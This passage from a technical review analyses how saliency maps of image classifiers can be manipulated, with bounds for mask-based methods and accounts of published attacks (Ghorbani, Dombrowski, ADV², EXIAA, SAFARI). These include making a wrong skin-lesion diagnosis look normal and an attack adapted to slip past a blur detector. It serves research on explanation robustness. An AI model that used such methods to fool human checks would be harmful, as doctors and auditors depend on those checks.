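The other difficulty is that a superpixel algorithm derives its regions from the image. Let $\kappa$ be the averaging matrix for the original image and $\kappa'$ the one for the altered image. The change in the averaged map is then

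$$\kappa' h(x') - \kappa h(x) = \kappa'\big(h(x') - h(x)\big) + (\kappa' - \kappa)\,h(x).$$

The identity limits only the first part. The second can be large even if the original map hasn't changed at all.

Region averaging can create an input jump that the gradient map doesn't have. For example, if three pixels in a row have intensities 0.200, 0.499 and 0.800, an algorithm that groups the middle pixel with the neighbour closest to it in intensity produces the regions {1, 2} and {3}. Raising the middle pixel to 0.501 changes the regions to {1} and {2, 3}. If the classifier is linear, with gradient map (1, 0, 0) for every image, the averaged map moves from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (1, 0, 0).

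Keeping the partition of the original image would prevent this, but the victim of an explanation attack may never see the original. For example, a hospital that receives only the altered scan has to segment that scan. A fixed grid of squares avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the image, but its squares cut across object outlines.

Gong and colleagues state the fixed-partition condition for SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image. They add that letting the partition vary from copy to copy works even better in practice. Averaging over many segmentations could plausibly reduce the effect of a moving border, but it would give no guarantee against an attacker who shifts all the segmentations in the same direction.

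### A bound for mask-based methods

Masking methods compute their scores from the network's outputs instead of its gradient. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) derive a bound for methods whose scores are fixed weighted sums of the outputs for masked images. These methods include occlusion, RISE, and Shapley and Banzhaf values, which come from game theory. A feature is whatever the method hides as a unit, such as a pixel or a patch. Shapley and Banzhaf values both score a feature by the average rise in the output when it becomes visible. Shapley values average over every order in which the features could appear, and Banzhaf values over every set of other visible features, all with equal weight.

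The bound assumes that the network's output, as opposed to its saliency map, has a finite Lipschitz constant $L$. Its derivation has three steps.

1. Hiding the same pixels in both images, and giving them the same fixed value, cannot move the images further apart. The output for each masked image therefore changes by at most $L\,\|x - x'\|$.
2. An occlusion score is one output minus another, so it changes by at most $2L\,\|x - x'\|$. The same holds for Shapley and Banzhaf values, whose positive weights add up to 1 and whose negative weights add up to −1. RISE has only positive weights, which add up to 1, so its scores change by at most $L\,\|x - x'\|$.
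3. If none of $d$ scores changes by more than a given amount, the length of the whole change is at most $\sqrt{d}$ times that amount.

Writing $\phi(x)$ for the array of scores, the result for occlusion, Shapley and Banzhaf values is

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\|x - x'\|,$$

with $\sqrt{d}$ in place of $2\sqrt{d}$ for RISE.

The derivation never uses a gradient. Ordinary ReLU networks have a finite $L$ even though their gradients jump, so the mask-based map has a limit where the gradient map has none. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a comparison, since it bounds a relative of integrated gradients. One of the terms in its bound is

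$$\left(L_f + \tfrac{1}{2} L_g\,\ell\right)\|x - x'\|,$$

where $L_f$ and $L_g$ are the Lipschitz constants of the output and of the gradient, and $\ell$ is the distance from the baseline to the image. For a ReLU network with a jumping gradient, $L_g$ is infinite and the bound is empty.

An attack can change a given network's gradient map by at most $2L$, because the gradient is never longer than $L$. Sarpong and Commey state that an attack can make this change arbitrarily large, but only its ratio to the change in the image has no limit.

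Both the gradient and occlusion compare the output at two images, and the size of the step between those images explains why the two methods differ in stability. Brightening pixel $i$ by $t$ and dividing the rise in the output by $t$ gives a score that can change by up to $2L\,\|x - x'\|/t$ between $x$ and $x'$. As $t$ shrinks to zero, the score becomes the gradient and this bound grows without limit. Occlusion takes a large step, from the pixel's actual value to black, and doesn't divide by its size.

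Pixel positions don't affect the limit on each score, just as they don't matter in the theories of the gradient map. Hiding single pixels in a randomly shuffled image gives the same limit as hiding compact patches, even though the resulting map may be extremely rough. The protection therefore doesn't come from making neighbouring scores agree.

### How the number of features matters

A 224 by 224 image has $d = 50{,}176$ pixels, so scoring each one by occlusion gives a factor of $2\sqrt{d} = 448$. Lin and colleagues show that their theorem also holds for groups of pixels if $d is the number of groups. Dividing the image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the size they use for photographs, reduces the factor to 28.

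The second factor is sixteen times smaller only because the two factors apply to arrays of different sizes. The 28 applies to a list of 196 scores. Displaying them as a heatmap means copying each score to 256 pixels, which makes any change in the map $\sqrt{256} = 16$ times as long. Since 28 times 16 is 448, the bound for the displayed map is the same as before. Each score can change by at most $2L\,\|x - x'\|$ in both cases.

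Patches can still help because their scores can be larger. Blacking out one grey pixel of intensity 0.5 moves the image by 0.5, while blacking out a whole patch of such pixels moves it by 8. Blacking out the patch can therefore change the output by up to 16 times as much, but the limit on how far an attack can shift the score stays the same. Lin and colleagues also note that $L$ may be smaller if it has to hold only for the masks that patches allow.

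For Banzhaf values, $\sqrt{d}$ turns out to be unnecessary. Lin and colleagues provide another inequality, which uses the combined length of the changes in all $2^d$ masked outputs instead of the largest single change. Its factor for Banzhaf values is $2^{1 - d/2}$. If no output changes by more than $L\,\|x - x'\|$, their combined length is at most $2^{d/2} L\,\|x - x'\|$, and multiplying the two gives

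$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le 2L\,\|x - x'\|,$$

however many features there are. Every Banzhaf score averages over the same large set of masked images, and one change in their outputs cannot push all the averages strongly in separate directions at once.

This carries over to an idealised version of RISE that turns each feature on or off at random. Its score for a feature is half the Banzhaf value plus a constant that is the same for every feature. An attack can therefore change the map by at most $L\,\|x - x'\|$, apart from brightening or darkening it evenly. In practice, sampling the masks adds noise. Lin and colleagues also computed LIME's weights for 10 to 25 features and found almost no difference from the Banzhaf values under the default settings for images.

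Occlusion lacks this benefit because each score depends on its own masked image, so an attack could in principle raise some scores and lower others independently.

The factor also depends on how distance is measured. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove similar bounds in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, with $\sqrt[p]{d}$ in place of $\sqrt{d}$, where $p$ sets the type of distance. Euclidean distance is $p = 2$. As $p$ grows, the distance approaches the largest change in any single pixel, and $\sqrt[p]{d}$ approaches 1. But $L$ must then cover an attack that changes every pixel by that amount, and it can be up to $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the Euclidean constant, so the dependence on the number of pixels can move into $L$.

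### What the bound leaves open

When the classifier's output is a probability, no masked output can change by more than 1, so occlusion maps can never differ by more than $2\sqrt{d}$. The bound is lower than this, and therefore useful, only if $L\,\|x - x'\|$ is below 1.

Ordinary adversarial examples give a lower bound on $L$. If an input change of length $r$ lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.1, then $L$ is at least $0.8/r$. For explanation attacks of the same length, the theorem's bound then can't rule out any change smaller than 80% of the largest conceivable one. The theorem therefore guarantees little about the mask-based maps of a network that is easy to fool with ordinary adversarial examples. Lin and colleagues conclude much the same, that the robustness of these maps in some sense reduces to the robustness of the model.

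If an explanation attack keeps the output for the full image constant, the limit for occlusion halves, because only the output for the masked image can change. An attacker can still change the network's response to the masked copies, which the user never sees.

Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative, mainly because $L$ has to hold for all possible images. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) likewise notes, for ordinary adversarial examples, that a global constant may be very large for a deep network while the gradients near a given image may be much smaller. A local constant would give a tighter bound, but it has to hold around every masked copy as well as around the original image. A copy with half its pixels black is far from the original, and the network may behave quite differently there.

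Khan and colleagues require the Lipschitz inequality to hold only for most pairs of nearby inputs from the data distribution, and they conclude that most such pairs get similar maps. For Shapley values, they assume that the distribution also covers masked inputs. A guarantee for most naturally occurring pairs doesn't protect against an attacker, who can pick one of the exceptions.

Better proofs alone won't remove the dependence on the model. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) studies a related bound, the product of the model's Lipschitz constant and the explanation method's, and gives a one-dimensional example in which the change in the map reaches the bound exactly. So no smaller bound of this form can hold for every model and method without further assumptions.

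Lin and colleagues' factor also depends on how a method fills the hidden area. It stays at $L$ if the filling is fixed, such as black pixels. Some methods instead fill the area with content that is likely given the visible pixels, which looks more natural. An attack on the visible pixels can then change the filling too, and the factor grows to $L + 2BM$. Here $B$ is the largest absolute value of the output, and $M$ measures how fast the distribution of likely fillings changes with the visible pixels. For some data, no finite $M$ exists.

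The theorem does not cover two kinds of mask-based method. LIME usually hides superpixels, and the result for groups assumes the same groups in both images. If LIME segments the altered image again, its regions can move as described above. Khan and colleagues mention a similar problem with LIME for tabular data, which can sort values into bins. Two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge may get completely different explanations.

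Learned masks are the other exception, because an optimiser chooses the mask and a small change in the input can switch the best choice. For $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, suppose the mask must hide exactly one pixel and lower the output as much as possible. The best mask hides the first pixel when the input is (0.501, 0.500) and the second when it is (0.500, 0.501). Allowing partly transparent masks removes the jump in this example, since the best mask then dims both pixels almost equally.

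### What rescaling does to a small change

The same two images illustrate what the bound means for the heatmap a user sees. The classifier has $L = 1$, and hidden pixels are set to black. For the image (0.501, 0.500), hiding the first pixel lowers the output from 0.501 to 0.500, and hiding the second has no effect, so the occlusion map is (0.001, 0). For the other image, the map is (0, 0.001).

The Shapley value of the first pixel is the average of two increases in the output. Revealing the pixel in an all-black image raises the output by 0.501, and revealing it after the second pixel raises the output by 0.001, so the average is 0.251. For the second pixel, the two increases are 0.500 and 0, so the average is 0.250.

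| Method | Map of (0.501, 0.500) | Map of (0.500, 0.501) | Change in map divided by change in image | Change after scaling each map to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (0.001, 0) | (0, 0.001) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Shapley values | (0.251, 0.250) | (0.250, 0.251) | 1 | 0.004 |
| RISE | (0.501, 0.5005) | (0.5005, 0.501) | 0.5 | 0.001 |

All three maps change by no more than the image does, whereas the gradient map changes 1,000 times as much. Lin and colleagues' bound holds by a wide margin. But the occlusion map, scaled to length 1, moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), exactly as the gradient map does.

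Scaling two maps $a$ and $b$ to length 1 limits the distance between them only by

$$\left\|\frac{a}{\|a\|} - \frac{b}{\|b\|}\right\| \le \frac{2\,\|a - b\|}{\|a\|}.$$

A guarantee for the unscaled map is therefore of little use if the map has a small length. Here, the occlusion map has a length of only 0.001, while the Shapley map has a length of 0.354.

Some rescaling is hard to avoid, because different methods produce scores on very different scales and a heatmap has to fit those scores into a range of colours. *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020) scales maps to length 1 before measuring the distance between them. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) works with two measures that ignore a map's overall strength. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two maps, and Kendall's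 rank correlation depends on whether pairs of pixels keep their order.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of saliency methods, takes absolute values and rescales every map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest 1. In the two-pixel example, this flips all three maps completely, including the Shapley map, whose scores differed by only 0.001. A third pixel with a score of zero would prevent this for Shapley values, because the other two pixels would then get 1 and 0.996, but it would make no difference to occlusion.

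The occlusion map is faint because either pixel can stand in for the other. Larger masks don't necessarily solve this. In the four-pixel classifier, hiding the pair {1, 2} lowers the output by 0.001 and hiding {3, 4} has no effect, so the rescaled map still flips when the other pair becomes the brighter one. The same could happen with a photograph of two similar dogs, since hiding either dog leaves the other to support the class. Rescaling would make a negligible difference between the dogs the most prominent feature of the heatmap, whereas on a fixed colour scale both occlusion maps would be almost blank, correctly showing that neither dog is needed on its own.

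## Attack experiments on pixel-level maps

Two-pixel classifiers show that a map can change abruptly, but finding out whether this happens with ordinary photographs requires a search. Ghorbani and colleagues carried out the first such search in 2017. They sampled 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly, and attacked the maps produced by three pixel-level methods. These were the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image and passes relevance back in proportion to the difference.

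In the main examples, each pixel's intensity could change by at most $\epsilon = 8$, about 3% of the range on a 256-level scale.

### Demoting pixels and moving the centre

Ghorbani and colleagues gave their attacks three different goals:

- The top-k attack lowers the share of the total saliency that falls on the $k$ pixels with the highest scores in the original map.
- The centre-of-mass attack treats the scores as weights and moves their average position as far as possible.
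- The targeted attack raises the share of the saliency inside an area that the attacker has chosen.

The control was random noise that moved every pixel up or down by the full $\epsilon$, the most an attack is allowed to change a pixel.

The noise alone changed most of the top pixels in the maps. At $\epsilon = 8$, the maps of the original and noisy images shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels for each of the three methods Ghorbani and colleagues used. An image of the usual size has about 50,000 pixels, so two random sets of 1,000 would overlap by about 2%. The noisy maps were therefore still clearly related to the originals.

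The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks reduced both this overlap and the rank correlation between the two maps far more than the noise did. The network's confidence in its prediction hardly changed. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack, but the attacks worked on it too. A smaller run on 100 images also tested deep Taylor decomposition, which is not directly based on the gradient.

The attacks worked less well on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs only 32 pixels wide. The change of network and the scoring may each explain part of the difference. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the top 100 of 1,024 pixels, and two random sets of that size overlap by about 10%, five times as much as on ImageNet. Rank correlation isn't affected by this chance overlap.

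### What noise changes and what an attack changes

Top-1,000 overlap doesn't measure how far the saliency has moved. If each top pixel's score shifts to a neighbouring pixel, the overlap can fall to zero while the heatmap looks the same from a normal viewing distance. Similarity scores that take location into account avoid this problem. Ghorbani and colleagues used a simple one, the distance the centre of mass moves, and of their three measures it agreed best with how much the maps appeared to change.

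By this measure, random noise scrambled small areas of the map but left its overall shape largely intact, whereas the centre-of-mass attack moved the overall shape. The centre-of-mass attack also changed the map more visibly than the top-k attack did, although the two had similar effects on top-1,000 overlap and rank correlation.

This difference matters for region averaging, which cancels any reshuffling of scores within a superpixel but not a large movement of the centre of mass. Ghorbani and colleagues take absolute values and scale the scores to add up to 1, so the centre of mass is

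$$C(h) = \sum_i h_i\,p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the position of pixel $i$. Averaging preserves the total saliency of each superpixel and spreads it evenly, as if all of it sat at the superpixel's centre. If no pixel is further than $r$ from the centre of its superpixel, averaging can therefore move $C$ by at most $r$. It can do so once for the original image and once for the altered one. An attack that moves the centre of mass by a distance $s$ must then move that of the averaged map by at least

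$$s - 2r.$$

With $r = 15$ pixels, a shift of 50 pixels in the original map leaves a shift of at least 20 pixels in the averaged map. The inequality holds even if the segmentation algorithm draws different superpixels on the altered image, as long as none exceeds the same size limit.

Ghorbani and colleagues did not average any maps, so this is a deduction from what their attack optimises. It also depends on how large the shifts are compared with the superpixels, since averaging could remove small shifts entirely.

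### An attack on a superpixel

The targeted attack comes even closer to testing region averaging. In one photograph of a trailer truck, Ghorbani and colleagues used SLIC, a common superpixel algorithm, to outline a cloud above the truck and made that area the target. With $\epsilon = 8$, the focus of the map moved from the truck to the cloud for all three methods, and the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck.

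The attack maximises the total saliency inside the target area $A$. For a fixed area, this total is just a multiple of the mean:

$$\sum_{i \in A} h_i = |A|\,\bar{h}_A.$$

The mean is the score a region-averaged map would give the cloud. Although it was not designed to, the attack therefore optimises against region averaging, at least for one superpixel and for maps of absolute scores.

Ghorbani and colleagues give examples of this attack but no averages over their 512 photographs, because each image needs its own target area. The examples show that an attacker can move saliency onto a chosen superpixel, but not how often this works or how often the chosen superpixel would rank first in an averaged map.

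### Copying the map of another picture

In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues took on the harder task of reproducing an entire map chosen by the attacker. In their opening example, the saliency map of a photograph spells out "this explanation was manipulated".

For the systematic test, they drew pairs of ImageNet photographs at random. One supplied the target map $h^t$, and they altered the other until its own map matched. With $F(x)$ for the network's outputs for all classes, the altered image $x'$ minimises

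$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|F(x') - F(x)\|^2.$$

The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the outputs close to their original values, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Unlike Ghorbani and colleagues, Dombrowski and colleagues set no fixed limit on the change to each pixel. They measured afterwards how similar the two images were, so the two experiments don't show which attack is stronger for a given change to the image.

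The attacks targeted six methods on VGG-16, a large convolutional network, with 100 images for each method. Three methods use the gradient directly: the gradient itself, the gradient multiplied by the image, and integrated gradients. The other three, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution, change the rules of the backward pass. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero at each ReLU, and pattern attribution multiplies the weights by patterns learned from training data.

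The attack succeeded on all six methods. Dombrowski and colleagues compared each manipulated map with its target by mean squared error, Pearson correlation and structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. By all three measures, the manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, and the altered images closely resembled the originals. Every image kept its predicted class, and the vector of class probabilities changed little, by a median distance on the order of 0.001.

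Results for the gradient were similar on three other convolutional networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. On CIFAR-10, the attack also worked against layer-wise relevance propagation.

Matching a whole map has a consequence for region averaging that follows from the projection identity. Averaging never increases the distance between two maps when both use the same regions, so

$$\|\kappa' h(x') - \kappa' h^t\| \le \|h(x') - h^t\|,$$

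where $\kappa'$ averages over the superpixels of the altered image. Suppose a hospital receives the altered image, segments it and averages the map. The result is at least as close to the averaged target as the unaveraged map was to the target itself. The attacker doesn't need to know that the hospital averages its maps, or which superpixels it uses.

Averaging could still weaken the attack if the original and target maps differed only in fine detail, because their averaged versions would be nearly the same. This is unlikely for two unrelated photographs, such as the dog and the cat, because their salient areas have different outlines and usually lie in different places. The inequality also concerns absolute distance. Averaging reduces the maps' norms, so the error in an imperfect match could grow relative to the norm of the averaged map.

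### Vision transformers

The networks in these experiments are all convolutional and date from 2017 or earlier. The results may not carry over to vision transformers, which many current classifiers use and which split the image into square patches and exchange information among all of them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* compared 13 saliency methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks are not reliable for transformers. Its stability test measures sensitivity to small perturbations, not to a directed attack with a chosen target.

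In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) attacked the convolutional network ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, whose patches are 16 pixels wide. Their attack needs neither the network's weights nor its gradients. It finds the class with the network's second-highest score and selects a photograph of that class. It then blends the photograph faintly into the original image at the points that scored highest in the photograph's own saliency map. The blending is done in one step, without gradual optimisation.

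The control is Gaussian noise. Pesce and colleagues measure how much a map changes by summing the absolute differences in the scores and dividing by the original map's total. The table shows their results for a 6% blend at the top 10% of positive scores. DeepLIFT SHAP is DeepLIFT averaged over several reference images.

| Method | Network | Change in map: attack | Change in map: noise | Change in confidence: attack | Change in confidence: noise |
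|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ResNet-18 | 61.3% | 52.2% | 2.50% | 0.93% |
| Gradient | ViT-B/16 | 75.4% | 40.7% | 1.76% | 0.46% |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet-18 | 57.5% | 54.2% | 2.34% | 0.93% |
| Integrated gradients | ViT-B/16 | 62.4% | 25.1% | 2.64% | 0.46% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | ResNet-18 | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.33% | 0.93% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | ViT-B/16 | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.41% | 0.46% |

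On the transformer, the attack changed the maps about two to two and a half times as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, it changed them barely more than noise did. When only the top 1% of positive scores were considered, noise changed ResNet-18's integrated-gradients map more than the attack did (25.1% against 21.8%). Noise also changed its DeepLIFT SHAP map more. The attack altered the images more than noise did, as measured by structural similarity, and changed the network's confidence more, so the comparison somewhat favours the attack.

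For the gradient and integrated gradients, noise changed the transformer's maps less than ResNet-18's, but the attack changed the transformer's maps more. Testing with noise alone would therefore have made the transformer look more robust.

By this percentage measure, doubling every score in a map counts as a 100% change, although the heatmap would look the same after rescaling. Pesce and colleagues don't report where the saliency went, so their figures can't distinguish scrambling within small areas from movement of a highlighted shape. The blending doesn't check the predicted class and relies instead on the average change in confidence being small. An attacker also needs photographs from the second class and a system that returns saliency maps on request.

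A different attack on transformers targets much coarser maps. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their map scores how well each patch of the image matches a given phrase, on a 7 by 7 grid. The attack raises the match between some patches and an irrelevant phrase, such as "ground" for a picture of a bench, while keeping the overall prediction the same. Unlike the blending attack, it uses the model's gradients.

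Babadi and Karimipour conclude that an attacker can manipulate such maps arbitrarily, but the changes they measured were only partial. They divide the number of top patches that the two maps share by the number that appear in either map. On ImageNet, this ratio, $J$, was between 0.45 and 0.55 for three versions of CLIP, which means that 62% to 71% of the top patches survived the attack, using the formula $2J/(1 + J)$. On Flickr30k, another set of photographs, 84% to 93% survived. The main results don't include a comparison with random noise.

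When Babadi and Karimipour removed the attack's main term for changing the map, the ratio was 0.72, against 0.79 for the full attack. A lower ratio means a larger change, so the reduced attack moved the top patches more, although they report the opposite. Overall, their experiment is some evidence that attacks can disturb maps that have no pixel-level detail, but weak evidence that attackers control where the saliency goes.

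*[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a reproduction study, supports an earlier claim that vision transformers' explanations become more stable under attack if one adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean up noisy images. This defence changes the image before the transformer processes it and doesn't require neighbouring saliency scores to agree.

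### Rough maps without a smooth control

The attacks by Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. leave little doubt that pixel-level maps are fragile. Showing that spatial roughness causes this fragility would also require attacking smooth maps of the same network under the same limits, or showing that rougher maps are easier to attack. Neither group measured the differences between neighbouring scores or attacked maps that are smooth by construction, such as RISE or Grad-CAM maps.

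The resistance of integrated gradients can be explained without smoothness across pixels. The method averages gradients, which dampens jumps from one image to the next, and multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from its reference value. If a pixel is 100 levels from the reference, an attack with $\epsilon = 8$ can change this factor by at most 8%, so part of the map is tied to the image itself. This protection is limited, since Dombrowski and colleagues also manipulated integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the image.

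When Dombrowski and colleagues replaced VGG-16's ReLUs with the smoother softplus function, the gradient map became less noisy and more like the maps of guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution. This suggests that these three methods already produce less noisy maps than the gradient, yet the attack still made their maps match the targets. The comparison is only by eye, and all six methods they tested score individual pixels.

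## Attack experiments on mask-based and low-resolution maps

In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) attacked one rough kind of map and three smooth kinds on the same networks, with the same limit on the change to each pixel. Their results provide much of the comparison missing from the experiments on pixel-level maps. The rough map is the gradient. The smooth ones are class activation maps, which come from the coarse grid of the last convolutional layer, and the maps from two mask-based methods, MASK and RTS. MASK searches for the best mask for each image, while RTS trains a second network to predict a mask in a single pass.

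The two mask-based methods, MASK and RTS, are designed to produce smooth masks. Their objectives penalize the mask's total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring mask values, so scattered dots get a larger penalty than a compact blob. If agreement between neighbouring pixels protected a map against attack, both methods should be well protected.

### Changing the class and keeping the map

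The attack, called ADV², is a dual attack: it changes the predicted class and steers the map at the same time. The altered image $x'$ minimises

$$-\log f_t(x') + \lambda\,\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $f_t$ is the probability of the class the attacker wants and $h^t$ is the map the attacker wants. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 8 steps on the 256-level scale and so the same as in the main examples of Ghorbani and colleagues.

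In the main experiment, the target map was the original image's own map. An ordinary adversarial example tends to change the map along with the class, so a user who checks the map might notice the attack. The dual attack tries to avoid this by changing the class while keeping the map close to the original.

Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs on each of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. They also attacked a ResNet-based classifier that took second place in a 2018 competition and sorts pictures of skin lesions into seven diseases. In the table, the success rate is the share of images that the network assigned to the attacker's chosen class, regardless of how the map changed. The change in the map is the average absolute difference per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

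| Method | Success rate, ResNet-50 / DenseNet-169 | Map change, ResNet-50: ordinary attack | Map change, ResNet-50: dual attack | Map change, skin lesions: ordinary attack | Map change, skin lesions: dual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100% / 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Class activation map | 100% / 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| MASK | 98% / 96% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
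| RTS | 100% / 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Steering the map barely lowered the attack's success rate, since the ordinary attack also reached 100%. On ResNet-50, the dual attack removed 60% of the change in the gradient map, 68% in MASK, 77% in class activation maps and 95% in RTS. It also reduced the change in Grad-CAM from 0.22 to 0.07. In the skin-lesion test, the attack could have shown a doctor a wrong diagnosis alongside a map that looked much like the one for the unaltered picture.

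Zhang and colleagues also measured overlap by marking the high-scoring area in both maps and dividing the shared area by the area marked in either. For MASK on ResNet-50, the overlap with the original map was 0.21 after an ordinary attack and 0.65 after the dual attack. For RTS, it rose from 0.29 to 0.93. The gradient had the lowest overlap of the four under the dual attack, so they suggest it may be the most robust. The measure could partly explain this low overlap, because a grainy map has to match pixel by pixel to score well, while two blobs that are slightly out of place still overlap.

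However, attacks that try to keep a map unchanged are an odd test of fragility, because they would succeed against a map that never reacted to anything, even though such a map is perfectly stable. Experiments in which attacks try to move the map elsewhere are more informative.

### Sending the map to a chosen place

For each photograph, Zhang and colleagues used a solid rectangle or circle, drawn at a random angle and position, as the target map. The attack again had to make the classifier predict a randomly chosen class, and it succeeded on at least 99% of the images for every method. The maps changed as follows on ResNet-50.

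| Method | Distance from the original map | Distance from the target patch |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Class activation map | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| MASK | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| RTS | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All three smooth kinds of map moved far from their originals and close to the patch. Class activation maps and RTS matched the patch better than the gradient did, but a solid patch is also an easier target for methods that naturally produce solid shapes. A further experiment used the map of a picture from another class as the target. The network assigned the altered image to one class while its map resembled that of a picture from a different class. The success rate was 100% for all four methods.

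These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that smooth maps resist attack. The attack also changes the predicted class, so it is not an explanation attack in the strict sense, and this may give the attacker more freedom to alter the map. But the attacker chooses the target class and the target map separately, and the attack reached both even when they were unrelated.

The total variation penalty doesn't stop an attacker from moving the salient area, because total variation doesn't depend on location. A blob over the dog and an identical blob over the grass beside it have the same total variation. The penalty does stop an attacker from producing a map of scattered dots, but few attackers would want one.

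For a fixed class, a class activation map is a weighted sum of the activities in the last convolutional layer, with constant weights. In a ReLU network these activities change continuously with the image and have a finite Lipschitz constant, so the map cannot jump as the gradient can. It still moved by half the full scale. A finite Lipschitz constant offers little protection when it is large, which is also the main weakness of the bound for mask-based methods.

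Smooth maps are in one respect easier to attack than the gradient map. An attack on the gradient map needs second derivatives, so Zhang and colleagues, like Ghorbani and colleagues, had to replace the ReLU with a smooth approximation to get a usable direction for the attack. First derivatives are enough to attack class activation maps.

### Attacking a mask that comes from a search

MASK is more awkward to attack because no formula turns the image into the map. The method starts a new search for every image. In simplified form, with mask values of 1 for visible and 0 for hidden, it looks for

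$$m^*(x) = \arg\min_m E(m, x), \qquad E(m, x) = f_c(x \text{ masked by } m) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(m) + \lambda_2\,\|1 - m\|_1.$$

The first term rewards masks that lower the score of the predicted class, the second is the total variation, and the third keeps the hidden area small.

The attacker searches for an image whose MASK result matches the target. This is a two-level optimisation because MASK runs its own search for each candidate image, and the attacker can judge the candidate only by the result. Running MASK's search to completion after every small change to the image would be very slow.

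Zhang and colleagues instead alternate between the two levels. They improve the mask slightly for the current image, work out where the next steps of MASK's search would take the mask, and change the image so that those steps lead towards the target. This running estimate can drift from the mask that MASK would produce, so every 50 rounds they run MASK in full and restart from its result.

Calculus gives the ideal direction. At the best mask, the derivative of $E$ with respect to the mask is zero. If the image changes slightly, the mask has to move so that this stays true, and therefore

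$$\frac{\partial m^*}{\partial x} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial m^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial m\,\partial x}.$$

Zhang and colleagues use the formula to justify their procedure, assuming that $E$ is smooth and has a single best mask nearby. The formula also suggests why an optimised mask can be fragile. If many different masks are almost equally good, $E$ is nearly flat around its minimum, the inverse matrix is large, and a tiny change in the image can change the best mask greatly.

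MASK was more robust than the other methods to a variant of ADV² that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their intensity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the methods may depend on the type of attack.

### The gap between the classifier and its explanation

Zhang and colleagues argue that one image can satisfy both targets because of what they call the prediction-interpretation gap. Each explanation method captures only one aspect of how the network behaves. The gradient describes the slope at a single image, MASK describes how the output responds to hiding parts of the image, and class activation maps describe the activity in one late layer. RTS does not use the classifier once its own network has been trained. An attacker has to control only the aspect that the chosen method measures, and the rest of the network can still produce a different class.

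Their evidence for this is that deceptive images rarely work on a second method. For example, images that kept the gradient map in place changed the class activation map by 0.24, slightly more than an ordinary attack did (0.22). They suggest that showing users several kinds of map could therefore expose an attack, but add that an attacker could optimise against all of them at once.

For integrated gradients, they argue that changing the class and keeping the map are conflicting aims. Since the scores add up to the class score minus the baseline's, two maps for the same class and baseline satisfy

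$$\sum_i |h_i(x') - h_i(x)| \ge |f(x') - f(x)|,$$

so a large change in the class score forces a large change in the map. But users normally see the map for the predicted class, and after a dual attack that is a different class. Both maps can then add up to nearly the same total, and the conflict disappears.

None of this refers to neighbouring pixels. The gap would exist for a rough map and a smooth one alike.

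Detection also depended on how much the attacker knew. A simple detector, which blurs an image slightly and flags it if the prediction changes, caught 98.6% of the images made against MASK and 99.0% of those made against RTS. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to account for the blurring, the detector caught 16.5% and 3.4%, respectively, and the maps stayed about as close to the originals as before.

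### Keeping the class and changing the map

*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) ran an explanation attack in the strict sense, which must alter the map without changing the predicted class. Its genetic algorithm starts with 1,000 slightly altered copies of an image and favours those that keep the class and whose maps least resemble the original's. It then combines and randomly alters these copies to form a new generation, repeating the process up to 500 times. The algorithm uses only the network's outputs and the finished maps, not derivatives, so it also works on explanation methods that are hard to differentiate.

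They measured resemblance by the Pearson correlation between the two maps and called an explanation inconsistent if the correlation was below 0.4. They also estimated how likely random noise within the same limits is to produce an inconsistent explanation without changing the class. The first four networks in the table classify CIFAR-10 pictures, and the last, Wide ResNet-50-2, classifies ImageNet photographs.

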